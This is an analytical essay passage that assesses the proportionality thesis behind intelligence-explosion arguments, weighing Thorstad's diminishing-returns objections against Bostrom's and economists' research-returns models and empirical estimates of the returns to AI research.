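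As Ord points out, whether progress in the two games is linear depends on the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. The ratio of two players' underlying playing strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. By the standard chess formula, a gain of 242 Elo points multiplies those odds by about four. Chess programs improved by an average of 37.6 points a year, which is linear growth in Elo but exponential growth of about 24% a year in playing strength. In July 2021 the best program was rated 3547, against a human record of 2882, so its rating was 23% higher but its playing strength was about 46 times as great.

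The odds of winning are a better scale than Elo ratings for testing the thesis, because Elo's zero point is arbitrary and a 10% increase in a rating therefore means very little. But a hundredfold increase in those odds is only 800 Elo points, which is hardly comparable to the difference in intelligence between a human and a mouse. Anyone who uses the odds to show that progress is exponential must therefore accept that a hundredfold increase may fall far short of superintelligence.

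A similar change of scale doesn't help much with weather forecasting. Errors in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017, so accuracy, measured as the inverse of the error, slightly less than doubled. Over the same period, computing power grew roughly 50 million-fold at the average rate that Thompson and colleagues report. Thorstad's description is fair here, but tiny differences in starting conditions can make weather very hard to predict, and this may not be typical of the problems an AI designer faces.

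Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One measure now meets that challenge as he worded it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Ord reports that this "time horizon" has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. But he warns that it could rise to infinity on a narrow range of tasks without the system becoming as intelligent as a human, so its growth does not show whether intelligence in general grows the same way.

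### From better designers to better systems

The proportionality thesis concerns how much a better designer improves the systems it builds. Thompson and colleagues studied what happens when a system gets more hardware, so even a perfect measure of the returns to computing power would not settle the thesis. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck in AI was software.

Better design can replace a great deal of hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess algorithm, running on a single computer from 1994, would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level several years later with far more computing power. This also makes the 88% figure for chess hard to interpret. Algorithms and computers improved over the same decades, so someone using a simple correlation can attribute gains to hardware when they came partly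 from better programs.

Returns to computing power still matter if designers contribute mainly by making systems use it more efficiently. In chess, playing strength is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the exponent 0.6. Suppose the same relation held for intelligence, and a designer 10% more intelligent than its predecessor could make its successor's computing 10% more effective. The successor would gain only about 6%, the next gain would be smaller still, and the series would level off about 27% above its starting point. For the gains to stay at 10%, each designer would have to make its successor's computing about 17% more effective.

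Thorstad also argues that the leading scaling laws for neural networks fall short of the proportionality Chalmers needs. These are power laws that describe how a network's prediction error falls as its size, training data or computing power increases. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, a tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by only about 11%. If intelligence rose with the same exponent, a designer 10% more intelligent would have to make computing 6.7 times as effective to produce another 10% gain. That is demanding, but a single breakthrough might achieve it. Prediction error is also only an indirect measure of intelligence, and a small reduction in error could greatly improve what a system can do.

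Thorstad's evidence therefore doesn't refute the thesis, but it shows that where the returns to computing power are low, the thesis requires small advantages in intelligence to repeatedly produce large advantages in efficiency. Neither Chalmers's example nor Thompson and colleagues' data measure how large those efficiency advantages would be.

In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a commenter objected that doubling an AI system's training or thinking time does not make its answers twice as good. Davidson's co-author replied that additional computing power could instead run more copies of an automated researcher, each working on a different task, which he compared to duplicating a talented engineer. The commenter expected the duplicates to share the same blind spots and run into diminishing returns. Even if the copies worked as well as Davidson's co-author hopes, research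 would go faster because there were more researchers, not because any individual system had become more intelligent. This could produce rapid progress whether or not the proportionality thesis is true.

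## Rising difficulty and the speed of takeoff

For extra copies of an automated researcher, as for human researchers, each improvement may take more work than the last. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the catch back. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in the shallows and bite readily. The remaining fish are warier and live deeper, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours, and then to days or weeks.

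His examples come from several industries. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The example closest to AI is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put far more labour and capital into research.

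Thorstad expects research productivity to fall for AI systems too. They would be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, which removes one cause of the decline, but they would still run out of easy discoveries. He concedes that rising difficulty may not matter much for a few steps beyond current knowledge, but over many orders of magnitude even a small rise compounds into a large one.

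### Harder steps and smaller steps

Rising difficulty does not by itself contradict the proportionality thesis, because Chalmers sets no limit on how much work a designer may put into a system. Suppose the first 10% gain takes a year, each later gain takes 20% more work than the one before, and each designer works 10% faster than its predecessor. The thesis holds because every designer still achieves its 10% gain. But each step takes about 9% longer than the last, and the 49 steps to a hundredfold rise take about 770 years. If the work increases by only 5% a step, the designers' speed grows faster than the work, and the same rise takes about 20 years. Rising difficulty can therefore undermine the claim that the rise will come "soon after", which for Chalmers means within decades.

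The answer changes if design capacity means the best system a designer can build with a fixed amount of effort, such as a year's work. In the 770-year example, later designers could not achieve a 10% gain within the year, so the gains would shrink and the thesis would be false.

If effort is unlimited, a slow designer might eventually find every design that a quick one finds. The two would then have the same design capacity despite differing in intelligence, which also contradicts the thesis. The thesis is therefore most plausible when the limit on effort is generous but finite, and Chalmers doesn't specify one.

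Thorstad claims that a fixed amount of research will raise machine intelligence by less and less, but he accepts that AI systems may have large advantages as researchers. The speed of takeoff then depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A single slow part can limit how much the whole process speeds up. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, so the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Improving hardware also involves mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

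Hardware is also approaching physical limits. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into the same area increases the energy flowing through the circuit, which can overheat it.

A software-driven explosion would avoid many of these obstacles because it would come from better algorithms and training methods running on existing chips. Software has limits too, but nobody knows where they are. As an input to its model, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI automates AI research, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. A millionfold gain in efficiency need not produce anything close to a millionfold gain in intelligence.

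### Bostrom's stronger assumption

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the supply of research and its difficulty in one formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as it does under exact proportionality with equal generation times.

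Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for each further unit of intelligence. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Chalmers doesn't need an assumption as strong as falling recalcitrance, and the fishing analogy suggests the opposite.

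Bostrom argues from history that if computer systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while design effort stayed roughly constant, each unit of capacity must have taken less effort to add over time. Thorstad replies that effort did not stay constant, as the eighteen-fold figure shows, and that doubling hardware capacity is not the same as doubling intelligence.

The point about effort is weaker than Thorstad suggests. Over 43 years, doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. A doubling in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, and took eighteen times the effort. The effort per transistor fell by a factor of about 160,000, so recalcitrance fell steeply if it is measured per transistor.

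Thorstad's other point is much stronger. If intelligence rose by the same number of units each year while transistor counts grew exponentially, each unit eventually took about eighteen times as much effort as it had at first. The same history therefore supports either falling or rising recalcitrance, depending on how we measure intelligence.

### The research-returns model

Economists have a more precise way to compare supply with difficulty. Charles Jones proposed the basic model for whole economies in 1995, and Ord gives a version for AI:

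dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly progress becomes harder as software improves.

Once AI systems do all the research, the supply of labour depends on the software. With a fixed stock of hardware C, doubling efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives:

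dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β. Economists express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
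|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 years |

An r below 1 slows progress but doesn't create a ceiling. In the bottom row, efficiency eventually grows as the fourth power of time and still rises about a thousandfold in 25 years. An r above 1 leads in theory to infinite efficiency in finite time, but r must fall below 1 as software nears its limits.

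Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities exceed 1 under the same condition, but their values differ. In the top row of the table, Ord's r would be 1.2.

### More researchers or smarter ones

In this model, better software produces more researchers, or faster ones, without making any of them more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". The model resembles Chalmers's fallback argument from speed and numbers, so r could be above 1 even if the proportionality thesis is false.

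The population could be very large from the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single leading company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. But numbers cannot always replace ability. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. They add that the model of research progress sets no firm limit on how much research can happen in parallel, although some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones and experiments take time.

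Chan and colleagues also consider a version in which software progress makes AI systems more capable. They again assume that effective research labour rises in proportion to A, but call this "potentially questionable". The assumption is close to the proportionality thesis, since it requires a gain in capability to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to improve AI. The true relation could be stronger, because there may be no number of mediocre researchers who can replace one genius. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective computing power, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

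### Estimates of the returns

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software. The naive estimate in the last column is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
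| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers is entirely above 1. That estimate is one of the least reliable, because its measure of progress comes from a general finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues used Moore's law to convert that finding into a doubling every two years.

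Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the program Stockfish. It is also the only one of the five with a central estimate below 1, though not significantly so. The input is the number of test runs that Stockfish's developers completed each day, so the estimate measures returns to experiments more than returns to more or better designers.

For the other four, Erdil and colleagues measured input by the number of people publishing papers, and their only data on output was an average rate of progress. They had to fill in the rest with prior assumptions, and they call the results tentative.

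Davidson and his co-author used figures of this kind in *Rebooting the Singularity* to argue that strong growth is plausible. In the online discussion of the paper, the co-author preferred the naive estimates because they seemed less sensitive to the choice of model. But the naive estimate for chess is almost three times the more careful one, which is a reason for caution. The same naive method gives an r of about 5 for semiconductors, because transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times. Semiconductors are Thorstad's main example of rising difficulty, but on this estimate they would support acceleration if research labour grew in step with transistor counts.

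The evidence for rising difficulty is not secure either. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole American economy and found an r of about 0.25, but they could not rule out that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. They think a similar criticism applies to the other industries that Bloom and colleagues studied.

Newer estimates are somewhat more favourable to an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and for language models the whole 90% interval is above 1. These estimates again use published papers as the input, whereas Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's staff and computing power implied an r of about 0.96. Both measures omit research that spills over from elsewhere, and correcting for this would probably raise r.

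Chan and colleagues averaged the three paper-based estimates, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency would then take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, provided that r stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress. However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, because r determines whether progress accelerates but does not alone determine how quickly.

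### When experiments need computing power

The calculation so far assumes that more labour is enough. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a fixed stock of hardware limits how many they can run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies this limit using σ, a measure of how easily labour can replace computing power in research.

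If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power easily enough that the condition for an explosion is still λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour contributes less, and λ has to exceed β by a wider margin. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier as software advances. In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible.

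They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, during which computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. Their estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced a company's total computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because realistic experiments may have to grow as leading models do. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

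The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption especially undermines the second estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, where σ equals 1. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, so they divide every estimate of r by three, which brings all of them below 1.

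Even a σ below 1 could allow a large temporary acceleration. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a value equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. At that value, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. If λ and β were both 1, rising difficulty would cancel this speed-up once software had become about 30 times as efficient. But reaching that point would take only about one and a half times as long as a single doubling of efficiency takes now.

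### Measurements of automated research

AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, so these models can be compared with recent measurements. Chan and colleagues collect several, but none is a direct test of the proportionality thesis.

Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI handled with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures show that the feedback loop in the economists' model is closing, but they measure how much of the labour AI supplies, not how much better the resulting systems are.

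METR's time horizon, a measure of what AI systems can do, doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. This is faster than exponential growth, but people, AI systems and additional hardware all contributed, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of better designers.

AI systems have also sometimes beaten human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. This skill is closer to design capacity, because a designer with better judgement wastes fewer experiments. But it is only one part of design, and a 10% improvement in such predictions might improve the next system by much more or much less than 10%.

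To test the proportionality thesis directly, researchers could give two AI systems of different ability the same computing power and time, have each build the best successor it can, and compare the successors on the scale used for their designers. Ho and Whitfill propose a related experiment that would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much software progress each achieves, to show how far computing power limits research. This experiment would test the proportionality thesis if it instead used AI researchers of different ability and held the budget fixed.
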